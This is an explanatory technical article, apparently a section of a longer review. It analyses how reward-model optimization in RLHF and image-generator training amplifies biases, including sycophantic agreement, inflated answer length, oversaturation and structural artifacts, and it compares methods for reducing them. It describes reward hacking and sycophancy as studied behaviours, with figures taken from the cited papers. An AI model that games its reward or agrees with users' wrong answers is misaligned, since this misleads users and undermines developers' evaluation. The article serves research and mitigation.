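Optimization raises everything that correlates with the score, including real quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this without assuming a normal distribution. The change in any feature's average equals the feature's covariance with exp(r/β) in the starting model, divided by Z. When optimization is weak, this is approximately the feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. A feature can therefore increase even if it has no weight in the score, because it tends to appear alongside a feature that does.

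The earlier linear example shows how this affects quality. Length and quality have a correlation of 0.4, and the learned weights are 0.46 for measured quality and 0.22 for length. If all the variables are normal, the weak-optimization formula is exact. The table gives the shifts for β = 1, measured in standard deviations.

| | Training on the raters' own scores | Training on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
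| True quality | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| Length | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Error in measuring quality | 0 | +0.46 |

Training on either the raters' scores or the reward model makes answers longer, because better answers tend to be longer. But training on the raters' scores adds 0.40 standard deviations of length for each standard deviation of quality, while training on the reward model adds 0.74. The last row shows a separate problem. The policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, so measured quality rises by one standard deviation while true quality rises by about half that.

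*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tests whether a reward model's scores predict if optimization will increase or reduce sycophancy. The researchers took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to another model's responses. As n grew, agreement became more common on these questions and less common on the others. The same optimizer can therefore strengthen or weaken a behaviour, depending on whether the reward model scores it above or below the alternative on average.

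### Where the formulas fail

The actual shift may be smaller than the formula predicts, partly because real features have limits. Developers cap the length of answers, for example, and the saturation of a colour can't exceed 1. Training also stops before the policy reaches its optimum, which algorithms such as GRPO only approximate.

If a feature occasionally earns very high scores, weak optimization can make it less common while stronger optimization makes it more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers use jargon. Plain answers always score 1. Answers with jargon score 0 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%, so their average is 0.15. With β = 1, training reduces the share of answers with jargon from 50% to 42%. With β = 0.5, which means stronger optimization, the few high scores dominate the exponential and the share rises to 74%. A developer who tested only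 weak optimization would wrongly expect stronger optimization to make jargon less common too.

The formula's most serious problem is its assumption that the reward model's weights hold however far the policy moves. In the length example, the average score ends up 6.7 standard deviations above its starting point. Fewer than one in ten billion of the starting model's answers would score that highly, so the preference data almost certainly contain no comparable answers. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that superficial correlates of quality dominate the score where the preference data are this sparse.

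Human preference for a feature may also level off while the reward model's score keeps rising. Let φ be a picture's colour saturation, in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose people value it at 0.2φ − 0.05φ², so they prefer stronger colours only up to φ = 2. For pictures like those the starting model makes, the best straight-line fit to this preference has a slope of exactly 0.2. Suppose the reward model learns that slope and nothing else about colour.

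| β | Average saturation after training | Change in score | Change in what people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.05 | +4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 0.025 | +8 | +1.6 | −1.6 |

At β = 0.1, training produces the pictures people like best. At β = 0.05 the pictures are no better than before training, and at β = 0.025 they are much worse, although the reward model's score keeps rising. The error comes from applying the raters' average preference to pictures far outside the range in the reward model's training data. Within that range, the raters made no mistake and the reward model matched their average preference.

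Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured curves of this kind for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall.

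### Answers that double in length

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 with GRPO. They took prompts from Arena and scored the answers with a Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how each model performed on two sets of chat prompts before and after training, with language models judging the answers.

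| Model | Test | Score before → after | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 77.2 → 90.6 | 1,171 → 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 50.2 → 53.5 | 778 → 1,670 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 66.6 → 85.8 | 1,139 → 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 40.1 → 33.9 | 737 → 1,993 |

Answers at least doubled in length on every test and kept getting longer throughout training. Scores on Arena-Hard rose, but the improvement didn't require longer answers. A version of Qwen3-8B that Li and colleagues trained with a length-adjusted reward scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers became 2.7 times as long and its score fell.

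This growth is compatible with the penalty that Fein and colleagues found for padded mathematics solutions, because the prompts here came from open-ended chat, where a longer answer can include more relevant content. Optimizing against a reward model that penalizes padding in one kind of task can therefore still produce much longer answers in another.

### Dividing by a small spread

GRPO can also enlarge small preferences, because it divides differences in score by the group's standard deviation. The result for each output is called its advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

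*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of four pictures. The scores are 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 in one group, and 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 in the other. The differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may be mostly noise, but both groups have the same advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

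This can make a colour bias stronger as a generator improves. Suppose, with invented scores, that each step up in saturation adds 0.001. Early in training, one of the four pictures has a badly drawn hand, which costs it 0.019:

| Picture | Score, one bad hand | Advantage | Score, no faults | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least saturated | 0.260 | −1.73 | 0.279 | −1.34 |
| Second | 0.280 | 0.47 | 0.280 | −0.45 |
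| Third | 0.281 | 0.58 | 0.281 | 0.45 |
| Most saturated | 0.282 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 1.34 |

In the first group, the advantages mainly train the generator to avoid bad hands, and one step in saturation adds 0.11 to the advantage. Once the generator draws hands well, the same step adds 0.89, about eight times as much. Dividing the scores by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the KL penalty also becomes about eight times weaker relative to the original scores.

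Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. They trained the generator FLUX.1 [dev] on 5,000 prompts, with eight pictures per group. When HPSv2 supplied the reward, its score kept rising, but at about step 160 the pictures started to become severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores each picture, the pictures slowly became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with the pictures degrading earlier under HPSv2.

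The next table shows how other measures changed. For the second and third columns, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each picture met specific requirements in the prompt, with style as one category. Wang and colleagues did not use the models PickScore, ImageReward or Aesthetic Score for training.

| Training reward | Prompt requirements met | Style requirements met | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
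|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 83.9% | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8% | 75.2% | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6% | 86.1% | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

Training on HPSv2 made the generator's pictures follow the prompt less closely, especially in style, as one would expect if it used strong colours whatever style the user requested. Yet all three of the other scoring models rated the pictures slightly higher after training. The higher scores may reflect real improvements, but they did not reveal the oversaturation. Checking one reward model with another is therefore a weak safeguard when both may share a bias.

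### Is the small spread really to blame?

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of an update but not its direction. If the score differences within a group were only noise, they would favour vivid pictures in some groups and dull ones in others, and would largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. The generator drifts towards saturated colour only because the reward model scores vivid pictures higher in most groups. Normalization therefore amplifies a bias that already exists, and does so most in groups where the pictures differ little in other ways.

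Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of GRPO's objective. They kept UnifiedReward but replaced each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in its group that it outscored. This substantially reduced the drift towards dark pictures, and the share of prompt requirements met rose from 63.6% to 64.3%. They conclude that much of the instability comes from maximizing scores, not only from flaws in the reward model.

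The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't confirm that small spreads are the cause. In a group of four pictures without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however close the scores are. Normalizing them gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages as in the group without faults, so win rates magnify tiny differences just as much.

Win rates limit the reward for an extreme picture. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven similar ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but with win rates the maximum is 1.53. The benefit may therefore come from removing the extra reward for outliers, such as a picture much darker than the rest. Wang and colleagues' full method, which met 69.5% of the requirements, gets its win rates from a separate model that compares pictures in pairs, so its result reflects both a different objective and a different reward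 model.

### Vivid colours and extra limbs

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the image generator Janus-Pro. Besides HPS, they used Grounding DINO, an object detector that rewards pictures containing the requested objects, and ORM, a vision-language model that evaluates whether a picture fits the prompt. They trained Janus-Pro on each reward separately and on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

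Training on HPS produced striking colours and vivid backgrounds, which often became oversaturated and unrealistic. The generator's scores on other measures collapsed soon after about 1,200 steps. Adding Grounding DINO reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM alone produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, so which feature was exaggerated depended on the reward.

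Whichever of these rewards the researchers used, the pictures often had structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets or a human body merging with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with such a fault and one without. The table shows how often each scoring model gave the picture without the fault the higher score, counting ties as half.

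| Scoring model | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 2 |

HPS did not clearly beat chance. ORM and Grounding DINO gave most pairs equal scores, understandably, since a detector can recognize a tennis racket whether or not it is bent. Aesthetic Score scored the faulty picture higher more often than chance would easily explain, so using it as a training reward could make such faults more common.

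These figures explain why training on HPS doesn't remove faults, but not why it would add them. If HPS gives faults no weight, training should make them more common only when they tend to accompany something HPS rewards, such as busy, colourful scenes. The generator may also have produced many of these faults before training on HPS.

Hong and colleagues also added their own reward model, ArtifactReward. It scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the question with a program that repeatedly had a language model examine the mistakes, suggest new wordings and keep those that best separated sound pictures from faulty ones, using only about 200 labelled pictures. The final prompt includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

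The researchers then trained the generator on HPS and ArtifactReward together. GPT-4o rated the resulting pictures from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
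| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS made the small generator's pictures more realistic and the large generator's less realistic. Similarly, HPSv2 helped one of Yuan and colleagues' inpainting generators and harmed the other. ArtifactReward raised realism for both generators but lowered aesthetic quality somewhat. The researchers expected this drop because the pictures had less exaggerated colour. The drop also suggests that GPT-4o has some of the same bias toward strong colour.

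### Following the gradient

GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the pictures it samples. Methods such as ReFL also follow the gradient of the score with respect to every colour value of every pixel, so they can find changes that raise the score but appeared in no sampled picture.

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step out of 255 changes the score by one millionth. Changing every value by one step in the direction that raises the score would then add 0.79 to it. The reward model would predict that 69% of people prefer the new picture, although nobody could see the difference.

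Small changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in image generators is a similar problem. Fine-tuning uses the reward gradient to adjust the generator's parameters rather than the pixels directly, so it can't make every possible change to a picture.

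Kim and Sim measured how fragile a high score is. Their sharpness measure is the average of

r(x) − min r(x + ε),

where x is a picture and the minimum covers all small changes ε up to a fixed size. In practice they take one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and record the drop. A large drop means that the picture's high score depends on details that a slight change would destroy.

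Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's gradients and tracked sharpness, a measure of how fragile HPSv2's scores were. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore's ratings of the pictures and −0.67 with ImageReward's, so both models tended to rate the pictures lower as HPSv2's scores became more fragile.

These correlations use other reward models in place of human preference, and Wang and colleagues' results show that such models can miss obvious oversaturation. Many properties of the pictures also changed together during the training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily will be correlated. The result is consistent with sharpness causing the decline but doesn't establish that it did.

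A training experiment by Kim and Sim gives some further support. They changed each picture and the generator's parameters in the direction that lowered the score, then calculated the gradient from there. This favours changes that still score well after a small disturbance. Ordinary training with a method called AlignProp raised the average HPSv2.1 score on a set of test prompts from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered the average PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. The modified version raised both, to 32.02 and 21.53. Since it raised the HPSv2.1 score much further, it may simply have been a more effective optimizer. A comparison by 17 people favoured the modified method, but Kim and Sim say it was too small to be conclusive.

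### What the optimizer can change, and who notices

Text gives an optimizer less freedom than images do. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so every change to its answer is a change of words that a reader could in principle notice. An image has a fixed size and a maximum colour intensity, but an optimizer can adjust hundreds of thousands of values by amounts too small to see. A text answer can, however, grow until it reaches the developer's limit, so the policy can gain a small reward for each extra sentence.

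People also take longer to notice some of these effects than others. Anyone who looks at the pictures from step 160 of the HPSv2 run can see that the colours are wrong, and the developers can go back to an earlier version. A gradual drift towards dark pictures is harder to spot without the originals for comparison. A long answer may look thorough until someone reads all of it and finds that the last few paragraphs contain little.

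Developers may take longest to notice a confident tone, because it can make raters miss errors, as it did with the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. If training makes a policy more assertive, evaluators may even rate the new version as more accurate. A developer who relies on quick human ratings could catch garish pictures and still miss overconfident text.

Some amplified features, such as long answers, vivid colour and attractive faces, come from human preferences. A preference that decides only a few close comparisons can, after optimization, affect almost every output. A moderate shift may please most users, as the saturation example shows, so developers need to know at what point users start to like the output less.

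Optimization also produces features that raters never liked. A rater might choose a picture with an extra limb for its lighting, but would be unlikely to choose it for the limb, and nobody chose a picture for a pattern of invisible changes to its pixels. Collecting more careful judgements of ordinary pictures may do little to correct these errors, because ordinary pictures rarely contain the patterns that an optimizer finds.

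To tell whether an optimizer is amplifying a human taste or a reward model's error, developers could save the policy at several stages of training and have people compare its outputs with those of the starting model. If people's preference for the new outputs grows along with the reward model's score, the optimizer is still giving them more of what they like. If their preference levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising, the optimizer has amplified the taste too much. If people dislike the change from the start, it was probably an error. The comparison should include some pairs with the prompt's specific requirements listed and the facts already checked, because otherwise raters may favour the same confident tone or vivid colour that the reward model scores highly.

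## Methods for reducing the bias

Developers can correct a bias by changing the preference data, the reward model, its scores, or the way they train the policy. The aim is to give a feature the right weight, which isn't always zero. Several of the methods overcorrect and penalize the feature when they shouldn't.

### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

Counterfactual augmentation adds preference pairs that discourage a reward model from rewarding a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, for example by making the answer vaguer. They paired each rewrite with the original preferred answer and marked the rewrite as worse. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and others from Chatbot Arena.

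Averaged over the five features, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
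| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Before the extra training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often. They had no excess preference to remove, so the training moved them away from human judgement.

Training on the new pairs, in which the rejected answer is rewritten to add the feature, can overcorrect and make the model penalize the feature. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.0 before the rewrite, and the feature adds w to the rewritten answer's score. The loss is −log σ(1 − w), which is 0.47 when w is 0.5, 0.31 when w is 0, and 0.20 when w is −0.5, so it keeps falling as w drops below 0. Pairs in which the preferred answer gains the feature and still wins would push w up. Developers could add both kinds of pairs, in proportions that match how people judge the feature.

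### Giving suspicious pairs less influence

*DynaCF* uses its test with stripped-down answers to find training pairs whose ranking seems to depend on surface features, and reduces their influence. Simple rules prepare the stripped versions before training. At each step, the current reward model scores them, and the program calculates

s = average change in the score gap + μ × share of versions that reverse the ranking,

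weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

The constant μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2 with its formatting and by 0.7 without it. The change is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. If removing the formatting reverses the ranking, turning a lead of 0.6 into a deficit of 0.3, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

The hard questions in the RM-Bench benchmark pair a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. The method raised accuracy on these questions from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model no longer rated the wrong answer higher most of the time, but it still did no better than chance.

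The weights have to change as the model learns. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which shortcuts to use, so its responses poorly predict which pairs will cause trouble later.

The method also depends on the rules removing only surface features. If a numbered list makes a set of instructions easier to follow, a drop in score after its removal may be justified, but the method still gives the pair less weight. Down-weighting doesn't teach the model that a feature is irrelevant, because the suspicious pairs still train it to favor that feature, only less strongly.

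### Random changes of colour

For images, developers can slightly alter the training pictures without changing their labels. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena's image leaderboard. During training, they randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% in either direction, shifted its hue slightly and added faint noise so that the model would depend less on low-level properties of the picture.

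Randomly changing the saturation of pictures by up to 5% is unlikely to remove a reward model's general preference for vivid colour. If saturation averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between pictures, these changes add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.014. In a simple linear fit, that error would reduce the weight on saturation by only about 1%. Larger changes would reduce it more, but they could also change which picture people prefer, making the original label wrong.

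The noise may be more useful, because it makes the model less likely to rely on exact pixel values. But an optimizer searches for the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, and random noise rarely resembles them. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2 [dev] on this reward model alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

### A separate head for length

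In 2024 Lichang Chen and colleagues proposed ODIN, which gives a text reward model two scoring heads, one for quality and one for length. Both heads use the same internal state, and they are trained so that the sum of their scores predicts which answer people prefer. Additional loss terms push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's correlation towards one. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. Chen and colleagues reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

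Zero correlation is too strict a target if longer answers tend to be better. In the linear example, quality and length have a 0.4 correlation, so even the raters' scores correlate with length. A reward model that gives measured quality a weight of 0.46 would need a weight of −0.18 on length for its score to be uncorrelated with length. It would therefore penalize padding, although the raters ignore length. ODIN also requires training a new reward model, and developers must decide in advance which feature to separate.

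### Removing a direction from the internal state

Null-space projection works on a reward model that developers have already trained. The model converts each answer into a vector h, from which its scoring head calculates the score. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this vector space that corresponds to the unwanted feature. For length, they averaged the vectors of verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is that direction, the corrected vector is

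h′ = h − (p·h)p.

For example, suppose h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p·h is 2.0, and subtracting 2.0 × p from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. If the scoring head multiplies the components by 1 and 0.5 and adds them, the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5 because the component along p contributed 2.0 points.

The method can correct a bias of either sign. It reduced both DeBERTa's preference for verbose mathematics solutions and the newer models' penalty on them. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to find the direction, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized verbose solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

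Removing the length direction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. A direction found using mathematics problems may not suit other tasks, so the researchers calculated a new one for open-ended questions.

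A direction for hedging was found in the same way, from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". After it was removed, all five models tended to prefer the direct version of a correct answer on questions they had ranked correctly, and the hedged version on questions they had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change.

Removing a direction can also delete useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence and measured whether each model still preferred higher confidence on questions it had ranked correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half of each component left the correlation unchanged. Developers therefore have to adjust how much they remove for each reward model, which requires examples with known answers.

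### Why projection fails for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions for which the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without a suggestion. The models preferred the answer that agreed with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and 60% to nearly 100% of the time when it was right.

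Projection could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The answer "yes, it's Canberra" agrees with the user whether or not Canberra is correct. If the model represents both cases along nearly the same direction, removing that direction removes the reward for agreeing in both. A better correction would have to depend on whether the suggestion is true, which a single fixed direction can't represent.

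### Subtracting points for length

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

corrected score = original score − c × number of tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.002 and a user asks how to replace a ceiling light.

| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Points subtracted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Long | 400 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

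If both answers give the same instructions and the long one merely repeats them, the correction is right to rank the short answer first. But if only the long answer tells the user to switch off the power before touching the wires, a careful judge would prefer it, and the original score ranked it higher. The correction still ranks the short answer first, because it uses only the scores and lengths, which are the same in both cases. This error occurs whenever the better answer is longer and its lead in the original score is smaller than c times its extra length (0.4 here).

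The relationship between an answer's length and its score may not be linear. In 2024 Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed estimating it with LOESS, a method that fits a curve by running a small regression around each point. For each answer, LOESS estimates the typical score of answers with a similar length, and the correction subtracts that estimate from the answer's score. The correction needs only a collection of scored answers, with no new labels or training. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 percentage points.

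Subtracting a fitted length curve from the score also removes credit for real quality when longer answers tend to be better. In the linear example, the score rises by 0.40 for each standard deviation of length, but only 0.22 of that is overweighting. Subtracting the full 0.40 leaves a weight of −0.18 on length, the same unintended penalty as in a head whose score is uncorrelated with length.

Pooling answers to different questions creates another problem. A request for a proof needs a longer answer than a request for a date, and the fitted curve mixes such differences with the reward model's preferences among answers to one prompt. Recent reward models' scores rise with length across RewardBench 2 but hardly vary with length among solutions to the same mathematics problem, so subtracting the pooled trend would penalize the longer solutions. Fein and colleagues make the same general point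 about best-of-n sampling, which compares only answers to one prompt. In their test of open-ended questions, projection reduced the correlation between length and score within prompts more than Huang's calibration did.

### Averaging ranks across image reward models

Combining reward models with different biases can partly correct those biases. Yuan and colleagues used nine image reward models to choose preference pairs for their inpainting generators. Each model ranked 16 candidate pictures for a prompt, and the researchers averaged each picture's nine ranks. The pictures with the best and worst averages formed a preference pair. Using ranks avoids comparing scores on different scales.

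GPT-4 rated the ensemble's pictures between those from HPSv2 and PickScore for brightness, composition and colour. Their overall quality was close to that of the better single model for each generator. With BrushNet, the ensemble scored 82.2 and PickScore 82.7. With FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble scored 84.6 and HPSv2 84.7. The ensemble is therefore useful when developers don't know which reward model suits their generator.

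Averaging reward models cancels their biases only when those biases point in opposite directions. If one model adds 0.3 for strong colour and another subtracts 0.3, their average has no colour bias, but if three models add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average still adds 0.2. Including more models that favour strong colour won't remove this bias. With the ensemble, BrushNet's colour rating was about three-quarters of the way from its rating with PickScore to its rating with HPSv2, which suggests that most of the nine models favour vivid colour.

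Yuan and colleagues found that their ensemble was still vulnerable to reward hacking, so they tried a calibrated version. It scores each picture by the share of other candidates it beats, and trains the generator to match the size of the difference in score between the two pictures in a pair. GPT-4's ratings rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. But this version amplified the biases that the reward models shared. To offset them, the researchers gave more weight to two models that had learned to match pictures with captions instead of predicting preferences.

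A larger ensemble isn't necessarily better. Leaving VQAScore, the weakest of nine reward models, out of one ensemble raised GPT-4's rating of FLUX.1 Fill's pictures from 87.6 to 89.0. For text, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors.

### Scoring one picture under two prompts

Shen and colleagues argue that combining reward models only trades one bias against another. Their method, SRPO, uses a single reward model but scores each picture twice, under a prompt with a desired description and under the same prompt with an undesired one. The reward is the difference. For a model built on CLIP, this is

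reward = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂),

where f(x) is the picture's vector and C₁ and C₂ are the vectors of the two prompts.

In an example with invented scores, a plain picture of a harbour scores 0.30 with "realistic photo" in the prompt and 0.25 with "computer graphics". A reddish version scores 0.32 and 0.27. The reward is the difference between the two scores, which is 0.05 for both pictures, so adding the red tint doesn't increase it. A picture that looks more like a photograph would have a larger difference and therefore a higher reward.

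FLUX.1 [dev] was trained with several methods, all using HPSv2.1, and the table shows the share of pictures that human annotators rated excellent. DanceGRPO applies GRPO to image generators. Direct-Align is SRPO's training procedure with the ordinary score instead of the difference.

| Training method | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
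| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The comparison with Direct-Align suggests that most of the gain came from using the difference between scores. With the ordinary score, the same reward model made pictures slightly less realistic than before training.

SRPO works only if the reward model has learned what the added words mean. "Painting" is common in HPSv2's training data and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is rarer, and training with it sometimes produced grid-like patterns. The subtraction removes only the part of the reward that is equal under both prompts, so if a reward model associates "realistic photo" with blurred backgrounds, SRPO would still reward blur.

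Part of the reward for showing what the user asked for may also cancel, because both prompts contain the same request. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.678 before training and 0.665 after SRPO. The drop is small, but it is a reason for developers to test both how closely pictures follow the prompt and how realistic they look.

### Penalizing length during training

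Developers can also correct for length when they calculate the reward during reinforcement learning. An additive penalty subtracts points for length whether an answer is good or bad, so the policy can gain reward just by writing less. Li and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths, and in each case answers quickly became shorter and much worse.

Their own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), divides the reward instead:

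adjusted reward = R / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄),

where R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α = 0.33, the value they chose, an answer of average length with a reward of 0.8 gets 0.60. If it were twice as long, it would get 0.48, a loss of 0.12. For an answer with a reward of 0.1, the same extra length costs only 0.015. A useless answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short.

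The rewards must not be negative. Dividing −2 by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so lengthening a bad answer could raise its reward. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing each score with that of a reference answer and converting the difference to a value between 0 and 1.

GR³, a length-adjusted reward, raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it matched ordinary GRPO's Arena-Hard score with much shorter answers, averaging 1,377 tokens. It also raised that model's AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 44.1, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it. Qwen3-8B's answers grew longer early in training and then shortened, so the length penalty did not prevent the policy from producing longer answers.

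With a penalty strength of α = 1, answers became much shorter but improved little. To choose α, the researchers considered a hypothetical answer with the highest reward and the average length in its group. They used the largest α for which such an answer would almost never have a negative advantage.

The length penalty can be strong even when rewards are low, although Li and colleagues argue that it is weak in that case. If every answer in a group has a reward of 0.1, for example, the adjusted rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides these small differences by their equally small spread, which restores the penalty to full strength.

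Like the linear correction, GR³ can reverse a correct preference. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.8 and is 1.5 times the average length, while another has a reward of 0.7 and is half the average length. Their adjusted rewards are 0.54 and 0.60, so training favours the worse answer. The researchers warn that answers could become too short in safety-critical uses. Since GR³ adjusts only for length, the policy can still gain reward from a confident tone or heavy formatting.

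### Withholding reward for known faults

A penalty for reward hacking can target a particular fault instead of a general property such as length. Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2 [dev] with both their reward model and checks of whether each picture followed the prompt. They then examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a photographic look when the prompt asked for another style.

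In the next training run, a vision-language model checked each picture for these faults. To detect unwanted photorealism, it compared the picture with one from the original generator. If it found a fault that mattered for the prompt, the program set any positive normalized reward from the preference model to 0 and left negative rewards unchanged. Avoiding a fault earned no bonus, so the generator could not raise its reward by optimizing for the detector.

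This design worked much better than using the detector's output as an additional reward. In comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained generator's pictures beat the original's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the version with an additional reward. But training without fault detection did just as well, at 64.2%. The detector had more effect on which pictures improved than on how many did. Wins due to clean text rose from 3% to 9%, and wins due to following the prompt from 9% to 16%.

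Averaging the parameters of the generators trained with and without the detector raised the win rate to 66.0%. The combined generator also scored higher with people on Arena's leaderboard, at 1,202, compared with 1,190 for the generator trained without the detector and 1,133 for the original. The 12-point difference between the combined generator and the one trained without the detector is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores.

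The same researchers also penalized unrequested additions, such as decorative objects. Applying this penalty to every prompt removed some clutter but also flattened backgrounds that people might have enjoyed. When they applied it only to prompts that called for strict adherence, the win rate rose from 60.5% to 64.2%. The right weight for detail can therefore vary by prompt, so a fixed penalty can't suit them all.

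People can build a detector only for faults that someone has already noticed. This also limits ArtifactReward, the separate score for structural faults that Hong and colleagues added to HPS.

### Watching for the bias during training

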